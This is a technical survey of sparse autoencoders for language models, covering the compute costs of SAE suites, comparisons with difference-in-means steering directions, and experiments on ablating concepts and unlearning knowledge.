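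For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. The largest base Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, with four SAEs at each of three sites per layer, which makes 744 SAEs before counting the extra ones at selected layers. Dictionaries that span several layers take even more compute, which naively grows with the square of the number of layers. The team reduced this to roughly linear growth and saved more compute by starting from SAEs it had already trained on single layers. Even so, McDougall and colleagues call good suites costly compared with steering vectors (which include difference-in-means directions) or probes.

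Other groups have been more selective. The Llama Scope suite of October 2024 has 256 SAEs for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and He, Shu and colleagues released it partly so that others would not have to repeat the training. In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published one SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The larger model has 80 layers, so an experimenter who wants SAE latents at any of the other 79 has to find or train another SAE.

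*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven of the team's own models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series with 14 groups of SAEs. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544. The SAEs are trained only on the residual stream, with widths of about 32,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100. All seven are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is a chat model.

Another Alibaba group, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), filled part of that gap in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 on 14 GPUs, covering three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They describe the training as expensive and promised to release the weights later in the year. Evidently, even a group inside a large AI company can find a full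 suite for an 8-billion-parameter model too much to finish in one go.

### The cheap end

Training a single SAE on a small model takes very little compute. In *Aligned Training* (2026), each SAE took about 13 minutes to train on one H100, with up to 65,000 latents and 50 million tokens, on models no larger than Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) trained on 74 million tokens, typically in half an hour to two hours, on older GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory. Those in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained on 123 million tokens in about three hours each.

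Training compute rises quickly with the size of the job, and efficiency varies a lot. *SAEPO* (2026) reports 8.1 GPU-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on A100s, the generation before the H100, for a wide SAE at one layer of the same model. An SAE for a slightly smaller model took 352 hours with the same text and the same ratio of latents to dimensions.

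The cheapest SAEs cost less mainly because they are trained on less text. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 50 times in a 50-million-token training run and 4,000 times in Google's 4-billion-token run. The shorter run may be enough for a common concept such as French.

Training on more text or with more latents does not always improve an SAE. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 to 524,288 latents and 114 to 909 million tokens, then tested how well a handful of latents could identify each of 113 text properties. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, a difference too small for the test to detect. Classifiers that used the raw activations reached 0.926. However, the tasks mostly test properties common enough to have labelled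 datasets, so a wider SAE could still be better for rare concepts.

In the same experiments, Goodfire trained an SAE 1,048,576 latents wide on one H100 that also held Gemma-2-2B. To save memory, it recomputed large intermediate results instead of storing them. It also used 8-bit numbers for the running averages kept by the optimiser, which decides how far to adjust each weight. These averages are normally stored in 32 bits. Training used 56.5 gibibytes of memory and took 0.78 seconds per step of 4,096 tokens. The run lasted only 200 steps, under three minutes, and Goodfire tested quality only up to half that width. At the same speed, training on 4 billion tokens would take nearly nine days.

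One person has trained SAEs for every layer of a fairly large, recent model. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE with 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The SAEs were trained on 110 million tokens of programming text and miss between 6% and 23% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer. The next section's method gives an estimate of about 17 H100-hours of computing, or about $35, if one pass of the model supplied the activations for all the layers. This excludes the cost of generating the part of the training text that came from Qwen3.8 itself. The suite's owner made it to help speed up code generation. It would be a poor choice for ablating a topic in biology, which hardly occurs in its training text.

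### An estimate for a 27-billion-parameter model

The small SAEs above are too narrow, or were trained on too little text, to show what a serious attempt on a larger model would cost. The estimates below do not come from a published account. They assume one SAE with 262,144 latents, trained on 4 billion tokens of text at the middle layer of a model with 27 billion parameters and 5,376-dimensional activations, as in the largest Gemma 3.

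Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and only the first half of the layers has to run:

2 × (13.5 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 1.08 × 10²⁰ operations

The SAE's encoder and decoder have 262,144 × 5,376 weights each, or 2.8 billion together. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections:

6 × (2.8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 0.68 × 10²⁰ operations

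The total is about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 120 H100-hours at 40% of peak, which costs about $250 at $2 an hour. The 40% is a mid-range assumption. Lieberum and colleagues reached 51% on Google's chips, while Goodfire's step times for an SAE of this width imply a quarter to a third of an H100's peak.

Saving the activations as 16-bit numbers would take 4 × 10⁹ × 5,376 × 2 bytes, or 43 terabytes. Google found storage cheap compared with rerunning the model, but that may not hold for someone who rents storage. At a typical cloud price of 80 cents per terabyte per day, storing 43 terabytes costs $34 a day. Rerunning the model costs about $150, which is less than five days of storage. An experimenter can also avoid storage by passing activations straight from the model to the SAE, as Goodfire did.

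The next table extends the estimate to more layers and sites, treating all three sites as the same size. The last row adds a narrower width of 16,384 and a second L0, matching Google's standard set for each site.

| What one trains | Running the model (H100-hours) | Training the SAEs (H100-hours) | Cost at $2 an hour | Activations, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE at the middle layer | 76 | 47 | $250 | 43 TB |
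| One at each of 62 layers | 152 | 2,900 | $6,200 | 2.7 PB |
| One at each layer and site | 152 | 8,800 | $18,000 | 8 PB |
| Four at each layer and site | 152 | 18,800 | $38,000 | 8 PB |

Running the language model takes more compute than training a single SAE. It adds little to the total for a suite of SAEs, because one pass over the text supplies the activations for every layer. Even the total in the last row is less than half of what Gemma Scope used for smaller models, because Google mostly used two to four times as much text and trained each SAE at about five levels of sparsity.

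Finding a difference-in-means direction takes very little compute by comparison. With 500 prompts of 100 tokens each, running the model as far as the middle layer takes 1.35 × 10¹⁵ operations, or between three and four seconds on the same GPU, which is less time than it takes to load the model. Running all the layers takes about seven seconds and gives a direction for each. The compute used for the single SAE would be enough to find about 130,000 such directions.

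A fair comparison should spread the cost of an SAE over all the ablations people make with it, because one SAE contains many concepts. But nobody is likely to ablate 130,000 concepts in one model. Using an SAE also doesn't necessarily save the work of writing a contrast set, since the experimenter may need one to find the right latent.

An experimenter who wants to ablate a concept at every layer doesn't always need the SAEs in the second row of the table. Batra and colleagues projected a single decoder direction out of all layers, which requires only one SAE. This method will miss part of the concept if its direction changes from layer to layer.

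### What the GPU hours leave out

The estimate assumes that the first choice of width and L0 is right. For work on specific behaviours, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, but Google had trained many combinations before recommending these. Trying four widths from 16,384 to about a million, with three L0s each, at the middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 830 H100-hours, nearly seven times as many as training one SAE. Developing a language model also takes compute for preparatory experiments, which is why Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI separate them from the final training run.

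Cheaper training can also cause failures that are hard to notice. SAEs trained with Goodfire's 8-bit optimiser showed no detectable difference on the 113 classification tasks, but they reconstructed unusually large activations, such as those at the start of a text, about 23 times worse. A different rounding method reduced this to about twice as bad and added almost nothing to the cost. For SAEs with learned thresholds, the average number of active latents (L0) was 17 in full precision and 70 with the 8-bit optimiser, under identical settings. Since a wrong L0 mixes concepts, an experimenter who didn't measure it could unknowingly ablate a mixture.

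Testing an SAE can take as long as training it. One round of tests takes about an hour of GPU time per SAE, according to *C²R*. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 SAEs took about 84 H100-hours, and testing them at many points during training took 500 to 650. Few people would test that often, but four of the six tests took 20 to 40 minutes each time, so even one full round uses a noticeable amount of GPU time.

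Describing the latents may cost more than training them. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens of example passages for each of 262,144 latents, it reads about half a billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that costs around $500, twice the cost of the computing for the SAE. Someone with a contrast set can skip this step, but the descriptions are a large part of a public suite's value because they let people search for a concept without preparing examples.

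A released SAE also needs storage. The one in the estimate takes 5.6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and a trillion parameters take 2 terabytes. To ablate one latent with a JumpReLU encoder, users need to keep only its row of encoder weights, its bias and threshold, and its decoder direction, about 11,000 numbers. With TopK, they have to compute all the latents to find out whether the target is among the k largest. For Qwen3.5-27B, each layer edited this way adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run the model. After training, ablating a latent therefore takes little more compute than ablating a difference-in-means direction.

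Licences matter less, but the SAE and the model may have different ones. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope under a licence that allows any use with attribution, while Gemma 2 has a custom licence, which anyone running an ablation must also follow. Some suites are also hard to extend. The Qwen team trained on text that it keeps in-house and filtered out very large activations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact filter threshold isn't public. Someone who needs a wider SAE than the team provides therefore cannot train one in exactly the same way. He, Wang and colleagues used an open dataset partly for this reason.

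Labor probably costs more than the GPUs, at least for one SAE. An engineer's pay for a day or so would exceed the estimated $250, and setting up the training usually takes longer than a day. Some of that time can go to debugging. At Goodfire, for example, none of the eleven ways of storing numbers allowed a wider SAE at first, because a few small quantities in full precision caused the largest array to be stored in full precision too. Fixing this halved the memory use. A difference-in-means direction takes a few lines of code, and most of the work is choosing the texts.

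### Renewal, and which current models are covered

All of this spending goes on one model, and developers replace their models often. Gemma Scope appeared about a month after Gemma 2, but Gemma Scope 2 came nine months after Gemma 3. Google's current *Gemma Scope* page offers suites for only those two generations. Google's interpretability team says in the Gemma Scope 2 announcement that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so a third suite is not assured.

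The Qwen models show how far a suite can lag behind. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, three months after Qwen-Scope. It gained users' approval faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alibaba counts more than 460 open Qwen models that it has released and over 300,000 that others have built from them, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). Qwen-Scope covers seven models, and many of the rest are finetuned or compressed versions. An existing SAE might work on these, but each would need checking.

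The strongest open-weight models are in a worse position. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the leaders in a September survey by Mozilla. The first five rows of the table below show the sizes of leading models of autumn 2026, using figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The other rows show models with at least one public SAE. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

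| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Public SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | None known |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion (42 billion) | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | None known |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | None known |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | None known |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | One person's suite, every layer, code only |
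| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | Qwen-Scope, every layer, residual stream |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Gemma Scope 2, every layer, three sites |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Goodfire, one layer |

SAEs may exist even where none are known, because individuals upload them without announcing them, as with Qwen3.8-27B. But the main public suites that He, Wang and colleagues compared in June 2026 were all for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with no more than 35 billion parameters.

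Memory is a bigger obstacle than the number of operations, which doesn't explain the gap. The computing needed to run a mixture of experts depends on the parameters it uses per token, so collecting activations from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash should take less computing than in the estimate for 27 billion parameters. But at one byte per parameter, that model fills seven H100s before any training starts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 35. Computing a difference-in-means direction requires the same machines for only seconds or minutes, while collecting billions of activations for an SAE would occupy them for many hours. For now, someone who wants to ablate a concept in one of these five models can compute a direction from a contrast set, but to use an SAE, they would probably have to train it first.

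## Experiments that set SAE features against difference-based directions and neurons

Researchers can compare the effects of an SAE latent and a difference-in-means direction on models that have public SAEs. Most of these experiments add a concept to the model's output, and only a few remove one. Results about adding concepts apply only partly to ablation.

To steer a model towards a concept, an experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and picks the multiple that works best. This tests the direction but hardly tests an SAE's encoder, which determines how much an ablation subtracts at each token. If a latent is active on only half of all French text, adding its direction may still make the model write French every time, but ablating it leaves the other half unchanged. Contamination in a difference vector also affects steering results less than ablation results. If a vector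 mixes French with fiction, adding it produces French stories, which a judge who checks only for French will accept, but projecting it out damages English fiction.

### AXBENCH

In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The detection test also included hard negative examples, which used a concept-related word in a different sense.

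The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the steering test, the best of 14 strengths was chosen using five instructions per concept, and the answers to five other instructions were then graded at that strength. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detecting (0.5 to 1) | Adding (0 to 2) |
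|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA finetunes a model with less compute and memory by training only small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction on labelled examples, both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write text containing it.

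Difference-in-means was far better than the described SAE latents at detecting concepts. It also scored higher at adding them, but both methods scored low on a scale that goes up to 2, and difference-in-means beat the SAE latent on only about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Its lead was larger in earlier layers (0.297 against 0.177 at layer 10 of the smaller model) and very small at layer 31 of the larger one (0.158 against 0.140). ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction, scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means, so an experimenter unhappy with a difference vector can find a better direction without an SAE.

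The detection results matter more for ablation, because a gated edit depends on detecting the concept. But the test texts may make detection look too easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept. For a harder test, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for difference-in-means and from 0.765 to 0.281 for the SAE latents. Most concepts are also rare in ordinary text, so a latent that makes this many errors would be a poor gate.

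### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of the descriptions used to choose their latents. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they instead picked the latent that best separated the labelled examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe likewise had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores.

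Detection depends on a latent's encoder, while steering depends on its decoder direction, so a latent can work well for one and badly for the other. For example, a latent may be active on every post about baseball even though its decoder direction has little effect on how later layers compute the next word.

Some latents steer well although their descriptions don't mention the concept, so choosing latents by description can miss them. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for latents that became active when the chat version of Gemma-2-9B was told to write in capitals. One had a description about rules and conditions in user agreements. Adding its direction, without the instruction, made the model write in capitals in 82% of tests, compared with 70% for the instruction and 66% for a difference vector.

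Researchers can select a latent by its description, by how well it detects labelled examples, or by how the output changes when they boost it. For ablation, a latent must both detect the concept well and strongly affect the output, because subtracting a direction that later layers don't use doesn't change the output.

### The rebuttal to AXBENCH

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that better selection would rescue SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged with topics such as baseball. For each latent and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, predicted the tag if the share passed a threshold, and compared the predictions with the real tags. Their score is a variant of F1:

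score = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen made false alarms more expensive, and for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, their setting makes w about 10.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a certain tag. A latent that detects 80 of them, with 20 false alarms, scores 160 / (160 + 202 + 20) = 0.42. A latent that detects only 50, with one false alarm, scores 100 / (100 + 10 + 50) = 0.62. Ordinary F1 would reverse the ranking, at 0.80 and 0.66. The more precise latent may well be better for steering, since the experimenter adds its direction everywhere. It is probably worse for ablation, because ablating it would not affect the half of the tagged posts that it misses.

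Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and latents with a low "output score", a proxy for steering ability that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had proposed. They used the 50 best latent-tag pairs to steer the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average score was about as high as *AXBENCH* reported for LoRA and far higher than it reported for SAEs. Prompting still did better. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to labels.

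This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that using labels to choose latents did not improve steering. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different concepts. Wu and colleagues had to use the best latent for each of 500 given concepts, however bad it was. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of latents and tags and kept the best matches, so they never tested topics that lacked a good latent. Their measure also favours latents that stay active over much of a text, as one would expect of a latent for a topic. Wu and colleagues ranked latents by their strongest activation in the text, which favours latents for single words.

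The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE latents steer well, but not whether they steer better than difference vectors, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compute difference vectors for their own tags. They took all their non-SAE baselines except prompting from *AXBENCH*, and the tags were probably easier than the *AXBENCH* concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope SAEs.

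Like Wu and colleagues, someone who wants to remove a particular concept can't swap it for one that the SAE represents better. They could at least use the rebuttal's method to check in advance whether any latent matches their labels.

### Single latents on particular tasks

Xie also compared single latents with difference vectors on four sets of maths word problems, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both methods started from the same contrast between prompts with and without worked examples. Adding the latent gave higher accuracy than adding the difference vector in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gap was on SVAMP, a set of simple problems, where Gemma-2-9B got 71% right with the latent and 56% with the difference vector. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, a harder set, where it got 52% with the latent and 59% with the difference vector.

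However, much of the effect seems to come from the first word of the answer. In the smaller model, the latent worked about as well on GSM8K as starting the answer with "Since" (18.9% versus 18.4%). In the larger one, the difference vector worked about as well as starting it with "First" (58.7% versus 58.2%). The test may therefore have measured the effects of different opening words more than how well the latent and the difference vector represent reasoning.

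Neither method was consistently better on formatting instructions. The latent worked better for capital letters, but for JSON the difference vector succeeded 98% of the time and the best single latent 44%. Xie found several latents related to JSON but added only one at a time, so the latent's score may be low because the SAE split the concept across them. The difference vector did slightly better for lowercase text (96% versus 92%), and the methods did about equally well across ten languages.

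Xie found no suitable latent for instructions to include a particular word, because nearly the same latents were most active with and without the instruction. A difference vector avoids this problem because one can compute it for any contrast, though it may not steer well. All of Xie's figures come from single runs, and the two methods used different steering strengths.

### Using an SAE to clean a difference vector

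Many SAE methods combine hundreds of latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ways of choosing them from a contrast set, such as picking those whose average strength differs most between the set's two groups. The steering vector is the sum of the chosen latents' decoder directions, weighted by their average strengths, with the directions for the unwanted group subtracted. This is roughly a difference vector passed through the SAE with most of its terms dropped, so the experiment tests whether an SAE can clean such a vector.

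The table gives the percentage of successful answers on three tasks. In a knowledge conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The SAE rows show the range across the four selection methods.

| Model and vector | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain difference | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, SAE latents | 68.5 to 70.0 | 45.1 to 65.6 | 72.3 to 80.8 |
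| Gemma-2-2B, plain difference | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents | 58.5 to 59.8 | 44.4 to 50.0 | 71.3 to 73.8 |

On Llama-2-7B, the SAE vectors always did better than the plain difference vectors, sometimes by a lot. On Gemma-2-2B the gains were smaller, and the plain difference did better on knowledge conflicts. Detoxification comes close to removing a concept, but it too works by adding a vector, in this case one that points away from toxic text, and doesn't set anything to zero.

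Liu, Wang and Zou found that steering didn't keep improving as they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 latents with a random selection from those ranked 51st to 150th, some of the mixtures steered better than the original 100. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, since latents with similar directions can have very different ranks. Adding each top latent's nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity, improved steering in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by up to 4.5 points. Ablating only the highest-ranked latents for a concept could likewise leave related latents in place.

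Zhao and colleagues amplify selected latents before computing a difference vector, to make the vector cleaner. They score each latent by the gap between its average activations in the two groups, divided by the sum of its variances in those groups, so a latent that varies a lot within a group ranks lower. They measure success as the share of 50 prompts on which steering produces the desired behaviour, minus the share on which the behaviour appears without steering.

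| Concept, on Llama-3.1-8B | Plain difference | Cleaned difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 28% | 30% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Sentiment of tweets | −2% | 2% |

The paper's summary gives gains of 4 to 16%, but the gains for difference-in-means range from 2 to 16 percentage points. With 50 prompts, a 2-point gain is one answer and a 6-point gain is three, so only the result for political speech is much larger than luck would explain. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven numbers of latents and five amplification factors, which gave the cleaned vectors more chances to do well.

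A reverse test gives better evidence that the SAE separated useful parts from noise. Amplifying the latents that hadn't been selected usually lowered the success rate. The test used linear-probe vectors, which had gained 4 to 14 points from cleaning.

In these studies, the SAE supplements a contrast set rather than replacing it. This suggests that a sensible way to use an existing SAE is to compute the difference vector first, then identify which latents make it up and drop the irrelevant ones.

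### Removing concepts: SAE latents against neurons

There is less evidence on removing concepts. Wu and colleagues mention a case in which SAEs gave the best available trade-offs for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, but it compares SAEs with raw neurons and not with a difference-based direction.

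They used Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to classify text by news topic, emotion, type of encyclopedia entry, part of speech and type of named entity. With each edit, they tried to make the model fail on one class, such as sports news, while still recognising the others. They scored each edit by the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. A second score uses the model's confidence instead of its accuracy.

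One of their methods, attenuation via posterior probabilities, weakens each latent or neuron according to how likely its current value is to come from the target class:

z' = (1 − p) × z

where p is the probability of the target class, given the value z, if all classes are equally common. Suppose a latent has a strength of 5, and this value has a density of 0.6 among sports texts and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 among the three other news classes. Then p = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the edit reduces the strength to 1.25. If the value were equally common in all four classes, p would be 0.25 and the strength would fall only to 3.75. Values far from the target's average stay unchanged.

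On Gemma-2-2B, Fereidouni and colleagues made 40 comparisons between SAE latents and neurons, using four SAEs, five datasets and two scores. With this method, editing SAE latents did better than editing neurons in 38 comparisons. It did better in all 40 with another partial method, which weakens each unit by a fixed factor that depends on how well the unit separates the target class. When they set units to zero, editing SAE latents did better in only 19.

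| Edit on Gemma-2-2B | Fall on target class | Average fall on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, partial, neurons | 36 points | 1 point |
| News topics, partial, SAE latents | 62 points | 2 points |
| Parts of speech, zeroing, neurons | 71 points | 59 points |
| Parts of speech, zeroing, SAE latents | 68 points | 68 points |

(The SAE in the table has about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93.)

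The last row shows a poor result for SAEs with zeroing, the ablation most people would try first, but it is little evidence about zeroing a well-chosen latent. Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed the latents that were highly active on the target class, whether or not they were also active on other classes. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, roughly 18% of the most active latents were the same for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so zeroing those is bound to damage all four. An experimenter would normally look for a latent that separates the target from everything else. The partial methods take account of the other classes, which may explain much of their advantage.

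The neuron baseline is also weak, because a "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after the last layer. A difference-in-means direction combines all the coordinates, so it could do much better than any single one. The winning edits also need labelled examples of the target and of every class to be preserved, and someone with those examples could instead compute a difference vector or use LEACE.

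Fereidouni and colleagues edited only the activation of the token that gives the answer, just before the model turns it into a prediction. This tests whether the model can still name the class, but not whether it would stop writing about sports over several paragraphs. The effect on fluency depended on the model. In the DeepSeek model, the attenuation method raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 when applied to SAE latents, but by less than 0.3 when applied to neurons, although the SAE edits were more selective on most datasets.

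Neurons inside the MLP layers would be a stronger baseline than coordinates of the residual stream. Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If that is right, it might be possible to ablate some concepts without an SAE or a contrast set. But zeroing a neuron would also damage any minor jobs it has, and many neurons may share the same job. The estimate therefore can't replace an ablation test, and the comparison with residual-stream coordinates didn't test MLP neurons.

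### A matched test on removing people from an image generator

In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) compare removing a person's identity in SAE space with applying the same removal to raw activations. They worked on CLIP's text encoder, which turns prompts into vectors for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The task was to stop the generator from depicting a public figure, such as Elon Musk, while leaving its images of related people, such as Jeff Bezos, unchanged.

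Their method starts with a difference in means. At each position in the prompt, they average the SAE latents over prompts that name the target and over all other prompts, subtract, and keep only the 48 latents that best separate the two groups. Let d be the resulting direction, scaled to length one, μ the average over the other prompts, and z the latents for the current token. The edit is

a = max(0, (z − μ)·d)

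z' = z − a·d

The decoder then converts the change in the latents into a change in the encoder's activation. Because of the maximum, a token stays unchanged if it is no closer to the target than the average for other prompts.

For the comparison, they applied the same gated projection directly to the activations, with the same people, prompts, random seeds and strengths. Both versions therefore use labelled prompts and a gate, but differ in the space where the projection takes place.

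| Measure | SAE space | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Drift in other images (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Facial similarity kept for related people (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The raw version removed slightly more of the target, while the SAE version did less damage, with about 17% less drift, though drift was tiny in both cases. The raw version scored higher on removal minus drift, 0.391 to 0.381, because the two quantities are on such different scales. The SAE's strongest result was on faces, where related people kept clearly more of their original appearance than with the raw version.

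This experiment is much closer to a test of clean ablation than the steering experiments are, and its result is as expected from the argument about overlapping directions. The concept can be removed without an SAE, but using one can protect neighbouring concepts. Training the SAE took only about two hours, on prompts from the same narrow domain, and one SAE covered all eight people tested.

This result may not carry over to language models that write text. The prompts were short and the person's name appeared at similar positions, which allowed a separate direction for each position. In longer texts, a concept can appear anywhere. The face measure is also less certain than it looks because it depends on finding a recognisable face in each image and on how consistently the original generator draws that person.

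### How strongly a model responds to each kind of direction

Another way to compare directions is to push an activation slightly along each one and measure how much the activations in later layers change. If a model stores and computes with many overlapping concepts, it has to suppress the small false signals between them. A push along one of its concept directions should therefore change later activations more than an equally large push along an arbitrary direction.

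In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, difference-in-means directions for Mandarin, gender and programming language needed much smaller pushes to change later layers than SAE directions did. The SAE directions behaved much like random ones, even when the experimenters pushed English activations along latents that were active on Mandarin text. Other research has found that a single difference direction can carry a whole trained behaviour. If SAE directions were no better than random, it would be hard to argue that they are the model's own concepts.

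Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reached a milder conclusion with a more careful test. They rotated an activation at an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They tested pairs of directions and mixtures of the two. If only the overall size of the rotation matters, after allowing for different sensitivity to each direction, the angles fit an ellipse, with an exponent p of 2. If the model is specially sensitive to the original directions, a mixture needs a larger rotation and p is above 2.

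For difference-in-means directions, p was about 2.3 across six models. For SAE directions, tested only on Gemma-2-9B, p was smaller but still above 2. Random directions and directions of greatest variance gave about 2. So the model responds differently to SAE directions than to random or high-variance ones, though the difference is smaller than for difference-in-means directions.

The effect is small in practice. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. With p = 2.3, that is about 5% larger.

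The choice of latents may also have disadvantaged the SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the 33 latents most active on ordinary web text, from a layer 2 SAE with about 16,000 latents. Very active latents at such an early layer are unlikely to represent specific concepts such as French or a biology topic. The difference-in-means directions, however, came from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts about a chosen concept. A fairer comparison would pair each difference vector with the latent that best detects the same concept.

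Even then, a strong response would not show that a direction represents only one concept. A difference vector that mixes French with fiction could have a large effect because the model uses both. The response test can help rule out directions that the model doesn't use, but checking an ablation for side effects still requires removing the concept and testing the model on related concepts.

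## Experiments on removing knowledge: what remains afterwards

An ablation can stop a model from writing about a subject without removing the information the model has stored about it. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to delete private information before publishing a model's weights, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a chatbot to avoid a topic. Several groups have tried to use SAE latents for unlearning, the deletion of knowledge from a trained model.

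### Biology latents in two small Gemma models

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove knowledge from the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma-2-2B. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Since guessing gets a quarter of these right, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma-2-2B.

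This filter does not remove all guesswork. For 39 of the 172 questions, the older model picked the right option in all 24 orderings of the options even without the question in the prompt. Part of any score therefore reflects clues in the options, such as their length, rather than knowledge of biology.

One latent in the middle layer of the older model activated on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Farrell and colleagues clamped it while the model answered a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, was about selective pressure from human activity.

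| Value of the latent | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | A, with a probability above 0.99, as before |
| −5 | Almost no change |
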